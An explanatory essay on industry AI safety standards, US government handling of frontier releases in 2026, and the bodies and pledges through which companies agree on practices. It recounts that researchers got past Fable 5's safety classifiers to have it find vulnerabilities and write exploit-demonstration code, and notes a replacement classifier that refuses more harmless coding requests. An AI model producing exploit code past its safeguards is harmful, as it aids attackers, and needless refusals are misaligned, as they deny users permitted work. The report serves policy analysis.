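# Industry-agreed AI safety standards and predictable government oversight

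## The argument for common standards and the government actions that prompted it

Industry-agreed AI safety standards are written rules of safe practice that AI companies settle among themselves instead of waiting for a legislature or regulator. They apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and to frontier developers, the companies that build them. Supporters make a safety case for these standards, but they also argue that if the companies agree on what safe practice is, officials will treat them by known and equal rules and stop deciding case by case. The argument about government gained force in the United States in June 2026, when the government drove one developer's newest models off the market and, two weeks later, had a second developer hold back most of a launch.

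### Terms and the four parts of predictability

A best practice is a way of working that most leading companies accept as sound, whether or not anyone has written it down. One example is red-teaming, in which a developer has people attack a model's safeguards before release and report what gets through. A standard is a written, agreed specification precise enough that someone else can check whether a company met it. "Red-team your model" is too vague to be a standard, because one company could spend an afternoon on it and another a thousand hours, and both could truthfully claim to have done it. A standard for red-teaming would specify who attacks the model, for how long, on which tasks, and what result counts as a pass.

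Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce such rules themselves, usually through a self-regulatory organisation, a private body with authority over its member firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Under co-regulation, industry drafts or administers the rules and a public authority approves and backs them, so a firm that breaks them ultimately answers to the state.

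Predictable oversight has four parts:

1. Known criteria. A company can find out in advance what will trigger government action.
2. Like cases treated alike. Two models that pose the same danger get the same treatment, whoever built them.
3. Notice and a chance to answer. The company learns what the concern is, sees the evidence and can respond before the action takes effect.
4. Stability. The rules, and the government's reading of them, last long enough for a company to plan a release around them.

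Predictable oversight can still be harsh. An example would be a government that, year after year, held a hearing on every model above a published score and then blocked it.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gives federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to the model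 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that an unsigned draft had set this access period at 90 days.

Trump also specified that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Developers could take only limited comfort from this, because under the order's general provisions every department keeps the legal authority it already has, and nobody gains a right they could enforce against the government. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its existing authorities.

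### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic had set them strictly enough to block many requests that were probably harmless. At launch, the company warned that no safeguard was likely to withstand every jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government notice of the release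 date several times and heard no objection.

Two days after the release, Amazon, a partner of Anthropic and a major investor in it, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

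On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties, Fortune (2026) reported, citing a copy obtained by Bloomberg News. The restriction covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called back to say that the models would have to come offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

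Lawyers call such a document an "is-informed" letter. Export law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately, that it needs a licence for a particular activity, without first publishing a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce usually writes to a maker of chips or chip-making equipment about sales to specific customers, mostly in China, and a public restriction often follows. Using such a letter for an AI model was new in at least three ways, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

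Commerce had never treated a model, rather than its source code or weights (the numbers that training produces), as a controlled item. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, it had told industry that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export, and Congress was then considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Part of its legal basis was a regulation about military-intelligence users in named countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied the licence requirement to every foreign person. A careful lawyer reading the public rules on 11 June would not have predicted any of this. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the letter, but courts have limited power to review national-security action.

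### Two accounts of the same day

By Anthropic's account, it had almost no warning. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on the Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", without offering details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., also without specifics, and that until then the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

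Officials describe a long effort to avoid the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays this account, along with Politico's reporting that officials regarded the controls as a last resort and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (Washington Examiner) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* (NDTV), also following Politico, reports that the talks lasted around 24 hours.

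That last figure is hard to believe as time spent talking to Anthropic, because less than 24 hours passed between Amazon's call on Thursday night and the letter late on Friday afternoon. But the company's version is also incomplete. In his calls with officials that day, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same, so he must have known roughly what the complaint was. Anthropic had some hours to answer by telephone, but it received no written statement of the evidence or of what would satisfy the government.

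The dispute over equal treatment also concerns what other models could do. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale without restrictions, showed the same level of capability as that described in the Amazon report. In fuller tests that Anthropic published later, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was arguing its own case, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. A group of cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

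In response, an administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the government. Anthropic had focused on what the jailbreak yielded, but the official was concerned with what the model could do if more of its safeguards failed. By that test, GPT-5.5 was not comparable. The position is coherent and a government could reasonably hold it, but no official had announced it before the letter, and the classified threshold that might have expressed it was not due for another seven weeks.

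The lack of a public explanation left room for suspicion about the government's motives. Earlier in 2026, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied that the two actions were connected, but Just Security noted that people were speculating about a link and that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would resolve it and whether other models might face the same restriction.

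### From partial release to GPT-5.6

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The US official told Axios that the engineers said the company had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by voluntary agreement, judged the changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter did not lift the licence requirement for Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, and that requirement stayed in force for four more days.

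Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account of rejected fixes. Both can be true if strong safeguards still fell short of what the agencies wanted, but neither side has published what that was. According to the official, the process ended with various agency heads gradually approving the changes.

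Meanwhile, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for about 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.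 It added that such a process should not become the long-term default and that it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases".

The government had only requested this restriction, without sending a letter, but requests carried weight after 12 June. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person had told Axios about the Anthropic letter. "Companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI had no view into Anthropic's talks, so it could learn little from its rival's experience. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and on 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light." "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, and decisions on timing and scope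 "rest entirely with the companies." That is a correct reading of the June order but a poor description of the previous two weeks, when OpenAI had kept its model from nearly all of its customers because officials had asked it to.

### The framework due by 1 August

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace this improvising. Its deadline was 1 August, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Latham & Watkins. On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August staff went through the final version with invited companies, and the White House indicated that it did not plan to publish the document. Uninvited companies and allied governments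 were left guessing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. They told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that this exempts the Chinese open releases that worry Washington most.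 The exemption may not help American makers of open models, some of whom fear that customers will prefer closed products that appear to have government approval.

Even the companies at the August meeting left without a copy of the document. Officials had forbidden them to scan or photograph it, so a month later they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that firms have little reason to volunteer for a framework they have never seen. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask for the criteria and to question the basis of the Anthropic controls, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*,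 a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. Later that month Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and announced a voluntary safety pact (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the June order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside check, and for giving no public criteria for "trusted partner".

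Measured against the four parts of predictability, none of the government's six actions comes out whole.

| Action | Known criteria | Like cases alike | Notice and a chance to answer | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Lacking: classified threshold | Impossible to check from outside | Present for developers who volunteer | Weak: other legal powers stay in force |
| Commerce letter, 12 June | Lacking | Disputed | Mostly lacking: hours, by telephone | Lacking: new reading of export law |
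| Partial release, 26 June | Lacking: no public test for a trusted partner | Lacking: approved partners only | Partly present: two weeks of talks | Lacking: interim measure |
| End of controls, 30 June | Lacking: no public bar for the fix | Impossible to check from outside | Present: joint testing and revision | Lacking: no rule for the next model |
| GPT-5.6 limits, 26 June to 9 July | Lacking | Partly present: similar limits, but by request | Partly present: a month of meetings, then a surprise | Lacking: two-week arrangement |
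| Framework, August | Lacking in public, vague in private | Lacking: open models and uninvited firms stand apart | Present on paper: up to 30 days | Untested |

Companies got better access to officials over the summer. By August, a developer that the White House had invited could expect a month of contact before a release, whereas Anthropic had got an afternoon. The first column barely changed.

### The argument in premises

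Anthropic drew a general lesson from all this in its post of 30 June. The industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, the company wrote, so developers do not know which findings to treat as urgent and governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It had begun to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and hoped that the work would become "the basis for systematic rules for the whole industry". Taken apart, the reasoning runs:

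- P1: Officials who face a possible danger without a shared yardstick improvise.
- P2: Frontier developers hold the knowledge needed to write the yardstick.
- P3: Officials can adopt what developers agree on.
- Conclusion: agreement among developers brings predictable oversight.

The events of June partly support P1. Amodei and the officials spent a day arguing over whether one finding was trivial or grave, and they had no common measure to settle it. But that does not explain why Anthropic got 90 minutes or why the letter lacked specifics. Just Security wrote that Commerce may have nothing to use except one-off private directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. On that view, officials improvised because they lacked a suitable law, and even with a better measure of jailbreaks, they would have had only the same export-control letter to use.

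P2 is about half right. Both companies had to send engineers to Washington, where Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown went over the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists, so officials evidently needed the help. But CAISI and the NSA ran their own tests and rejected Anthropic's first fixes, and the original flaw came to light through Amazon. Developers also know less than the government about some relevant matters, such as which foreign groups are trying to use these models and for what. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, based on evidence that nobody has made public. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. If developers alone wrote the standard for measuring national-security risk, it would leave out such information.

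P3 obscures the difference between what can happen and what will happen. The August framework is the closest thing to a test of P3 so far, and the result was discouraging. Three leading developers commented on the draft and industry returned marked-up text, but the final document was secret and left its central terms undefined. However, the companies had commented separately and had no finished common standard to offer. A precise text backed by every major developer might have been harder to ignore.

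The argument for common standards can have three different conclusions, and how strong its premises must be depends on which one a supporter wants. The strongest is that predictable oversight is impossible without industry agreement. Strictly speaking, this is false. Mayer Brown observed that once Commerce had identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish them in an existing export-control category meant for new technologies, and every developer would then know the threshold. That takes a government decision but no agreement among companies. Supporters can still argue that, in practice, officials acting alone would choose the wrong parameters or let them become outdated, and evidence for this has to come from places where government acted first.

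A second, more modest conclusion is that agreeing on a common scale helps, which is plausible. With one, the two sides on 12 June could have argued about a score. But the scale would not be neutral, because whoever writes it decides what it measures. Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak a low mark for capability gain if weaker models can already do the same thing, which matches Anthropic's position in June. An official concerned about what lay behind the safeguards would want a different scale.

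The leading companies do not quite assert the third possible conclusion, that agreement is sufficient, though a casual listener might take it from the slogan. Anthropic had given notice of its release and let the government test the safeguards beforehand, and it still received the letter. On 12 June it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and it now wants the common rules "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers. A standard that companies write can supply criteria, which let outsiders check whether similar cases were treated alike. The other two parts of predictability are restraints on the government. No agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can oblige a Commerce Secretary to show the evidence before acting, or to interpret export law in July as the department did in May.

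## How AI companies agree on common safety practices

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented separately on the White House's draft framework in the summer of 2026, although all three had belonged to the same safety organisation for three years. By then they had joint reports, a confidential channel for warnings and several shared pledges, but no text precise enough to give officials as the industry's standard. Part of the reason is the way companies reach agreement. They can work through a body of their own, the formal standards system, pledges that a government brokers, or trade associations. These routes differ in who may take part, who writes the text and what happens when somebody objects.

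### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading developers share safety practices through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023 and promised to support industry standards, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. The Forum can consult universities that study these models and banks that depend on them, but it cannot admit them as members.

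The member companies fund the Forum and, with philanthropic donors, set up an AI Safety Fund. The fund has allocated more than $10 million to outside research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). One project tested how well models handle practical problems in virology. The Forum itself works on biology, cyber, nuclear, AI security and safety frameworks. Its staff bring together specialists from the member companies and publish the results under the Forum's name, as short issue briefs or longer technical reports. The technical series began in April 2025 and covers how to assess a model's capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and work with outside assessors.

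Outsiders can't easily see how members of the Frontier Model Forum settle disagreements. The Forum's website has sections for briefs, reports, public comments and news, but none for drafts, objections or votes. Readers learn what all six companies could accept, but not what any one of them refused, or whether a sentence is vague because the science is uncertain or because members disagreed.

In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to warn each other about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, it covers flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, and threats such as a hostile group or a new method of attack. It also covers "capabilities of concern", abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports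 that by February 2026 members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Staff had also used the exchanges to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could as easily come from a researcher as from an attacker. The exchanges are confidential, so the public must rely on the Forum's account of how useful they were.

An issue brief of 12 May 2026 grew out of this work. People were treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that rules built on this confusion would be either too broad to act on or too narrow to allow real oversight. The brief therefore defines each term separately. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, in any direction, among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated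 public authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. Incident response means containing the damage. Two days after the brief was published, the same material appeared as slides at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, under the title *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Three weeks later, the Forum testified at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security.

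The Frontier Model Forum produced its brief quickly, which put its vocabulary in front of officials while they were still forming their own. But the Forum described the brief as a high-level overview, and it defines terms without setting tests that someone could pass or fail, as a standard would. The events of June exposed this gap. The brief describes voluntary exchanges with government as something that could be informal, with both sides agreeing on what was useful to share. Amazon's call about Fable 5 looked much like this, but officials treated it as a formal report of a serious incident. Amazon and Anthropic were both members of the Forum and had a private channel for reporting jailbreaks, but neither the channel nor the brief provided a common way to grade one.

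Revision is similarly informal. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum aims to refine its information-sharing function over time. It can issue a new brief whenever its members see a need, but it has no public timetable requiring it to revisit old ones.

### Formal standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards on subjects from screw threads to information security. Their joint subcommittee on AI is called SC 42. Its voting members are national standards bodies, each with one vote regardless of the size of the country's AI industry. Organizations of any size, from OpenAI to a small consumer association, can take part by joining the committee that prepares their country's position or by having their national body nominate one of their employees as an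 expert.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for this work, a standard normally goes through these steps:

1. Someone, usually a national body, proposes a standard. The members vote on whether to begin, and several must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. National bodies comment on it clause by clause, and the group records what it did with each comment.
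3. National bodies vote on a full draft over twelve weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A country that votes no must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count.
4. After publication, members review the standard at least every five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

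ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement marked by the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with an interest in the outcome. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, so one company cannot block a text, but a committee must try to reconcile opposing views before it outvotes a major group. Members who think a committee has broken the rules can appeal to a higher body.

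National standards bodies have their own safeguards. The American National Standards Institute, which represents the United States in ISO, requires standards committees under its rules to be open to anyone directly and materially affected, not to be dominated by any single interest, and to allow appeals. A committee writing a safety standard traditionally counts as balanced if no category of interest, such as producers or users, makes up more than a third of its members. The Frontier Model Forum would fail that test because all its members are producers.

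ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, came out of this system. It specifies an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its systems affect individuals and society, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. An accredited outside body can then certify that the management system meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 fits the definition of a standard much better than anything the Forum has published, because two competent auditors with the same evidence should reach roughly the same conclusion.

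ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a hospital that buys scheduling software as well as to a frontier developer, so it doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous or how good a model may be at hacking before the developer must hold it back. The organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that it chose them properly and follows them. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification, but this could not have settled the argument over Fable 5, which concerned the severity of one finding rather than whether Anthropic had a process.

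SC 42 could in principle write a standard for frontier risks, but ISO schedules its projects to take 18 to 36 months, and some of the relevant evidence is secret for commercial reasons or because it concerns weapons. Many of the national bodies that vote represent countries without a frontier developer and have few people who have tested a frontier model. ISO also offers documents with lighter requirements and shorter procedures, which might suit a first attempt at a common test method. A pass mark for biological or cyber risk would be much harder to agree on, since rival countries would be voting on it.

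### Pledges that governments broker

A government can get companies to agree on a text much faster by inviting a few chief executives and setting a date. The Biden administration did this on 21 July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the pledges as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies' promises included testing models internally and externally before release, protecting model weights, helping users recognise AI-generated content and reporting publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later, so this industry body was partly the result of a government request.

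Several of the 2023 pledges applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market. The text included neither a measure of overall power nor a procedure for amendment. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Samsung, Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it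 could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The governments and companies did not agree on common thresholds, and left each company to choose its own.

The pact that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has two names. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks noted in *AISN #83* (2026), and Basu (2026) also used that name in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Both names refer to the same document, since the date, signatories and contents match. Joint Commitment is the better name, because "super intelligence" here is only Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

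Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord committing them to four layers of control around frontier models. The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any tendency to break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

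The third layer shows how little the signatories had to agree on. The outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the developer decides what is intended. If one company means to stop nearly all requests for help with hacking and another means to stop only the most blatant, both can pass. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the document a path toward a self-regulation standard, which seems about right if that means it is not yet such a standard.

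Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no means of enforcing it. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force has since added deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the internal teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for the controls and the board committees. The teams that check the controls are due a month before the controls, perhaps because the task force wanted them to help with the design. The wording of this pledge and the earlier ones makes it difficult to check whether companies have kept them.

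The Dumfries House Principles came from an even looser process. On 17 September 2026 King Charles hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief and the British AI minister attended, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then ran eleven weeks of confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but there is no public record of what the disagreement was about.

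The principles call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions and for a fair distribution of AI's benefits, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, more accurately calls them values. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names the companies only as contributors, and Faisal reports that the text carries no list of signatories, although some reports call the companies signatories. The foundation also says it does not intend to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and added that engineers would have to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's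 life and by testing and monitoring the system, which is most of the work of writing a standard.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the pledges of July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026, each of which was a new text. No government has returned to an earlier pledge with the same companies to tighten the clauses that were too vague. New administrations and new hosts want their own announcements. Political attention gets pledges agreed quickly, but it also leads governments to write new pledges rather than revise old ones, which makes it harder for companies to predict what officials will expect in two years.

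### Trade associations

Trade associations represent companies to governments, and some also write guidance for their members. A document can be treated as guidance if it is meant to change how member companies work, and as lobbying if it is meant to persuade a government to act or refrain from acting.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington association whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, both helps develop common safety practices and lobbies government. In 2024 it published an *AI Accountability Framework*, which divides responsibility for risk assessment and testing between the companies that develop AI systems, those that build them into products and those that use them. In January 2025 it urged the Biden administration not to issue a last-minute rule restricting exports of AI chips. ITI also sponsors and administers the American committee that takes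 part in SC 42's work on ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards. That committee follows formal rules of openness and balance that do not apply to ITI's lobbying. The arrangement is legitimate and rather useful, but an official who receives an "industry position" from such an organisation should ask whether it came from the formal standards process or from lobbying.

Other groups focus more clearly on either lobbying or technical work. Chamber of Progress, whose corporate backers have included Google and Amazon, lobbied in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that the governor vetoed. The Coalition for Secure AI, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others launched in July 2024, produces open technical guidance on securing AI systems, and anyone may contribute to its projects. The Frontier Model Forum is closer to the Coalition, though it also tries to persuade policymakers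 through public comments and congressional testimony.

Association staff typically write the first draft, and policy specialists from member companies comment until no important member objects. Because dozens of members have different businesses, the easiest way to resolve an objection is to cut the detail that prompted it. Associations can produce a letter in days when a bill is moving, but they have less reason to revisit their technical guidance once the legislative session is over.

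### Speed, openness and precision

| Route | Speed | Openness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Months for a brief; 20 months from founding to the information-sharing agreement | Developers only; finished reports are public, deliberations are not | Medium: common terms and methods, no common pass mark |
| ISO/IEC and national bodies | Usually 18 to 36 months, then review within five years | High: national votes, rules on balance, appeals | High for management processes, none for dangerous capabilities |
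| Government-brokered pledges | Weeks to months; eleven weeks for Dumfries House | Invited companies only | Low; the Seoul commitments are the most specific |
| Trade associations | Days for a letter, months for guidance | Mostly paying members | Low to medium |

The Seoul commitments are a partial exception to the trade-off between speed and precision in the table, since they combined a political deadline with fairly detailed instructions on what a document had to contain. The quick texts are vague mainly because vagueness lets companies sign without first settling their disagreements. A slow procedure does not by itself resolve those disagreements. ISO/IEC 42001 is precise about management but leaves the level of acceptable risk to each organisation.

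The routes also involve different companies. Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment but were not among the Forum's six members after its 2024 expansion. Microsoft and Amazon were Forum members but did not sign. An official who treated either text as the industry standard would overlook some large companies that had not agreed to it.

### How the safety framework spread

Safety frameworks, the most successful common practice so far, came about through more than one route. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first prominent example, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. When testing showed that a model had reached the next level, the company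 had to have stronger safeguards in place before going further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, had worked on the idea and published a general version the same month, which made it easier for other companies to copy.

Soon afterward, before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and included this kind of scaling policy in its description of good practice. OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. By then three companies had adopted such policies. In the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies promised to do so by a fixed date.

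The Paris AI summit mattered less to company safety frameworks than the deadline attached to it. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the frameworks were presented off-site, in hotels around the city. Yet Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a framework or a draft in time for the deadline, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. The next month, the Frontier Model Forum began a technical series on how to write and apply them. California has since legally required large developers to publish frameworks, under an act that Ziosi (2026) examined in *Trust but Verify* a year after it passed.

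In its annual report, the Forum claimed "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". It deserves credit for elaborating them, but the chronology supports little more. Anthropic published its policy less than two months after the Forum was founded, before the Forum had an executive director. An outside non-profit generalized Anthropic's example, governments set a deadline, and the Forum filled in the method afterwards. If other practices follow this pattern, one company may be able to start before the others agree, but reluctant companies may not follow until a government steps in.

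The form of AI companies' safety frameworks has spread more than the content. One difference is in the dangers they cover. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as a category that could trigger safeguards and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model that is unusually good at changing people's minds could therefore trigger a formal process at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

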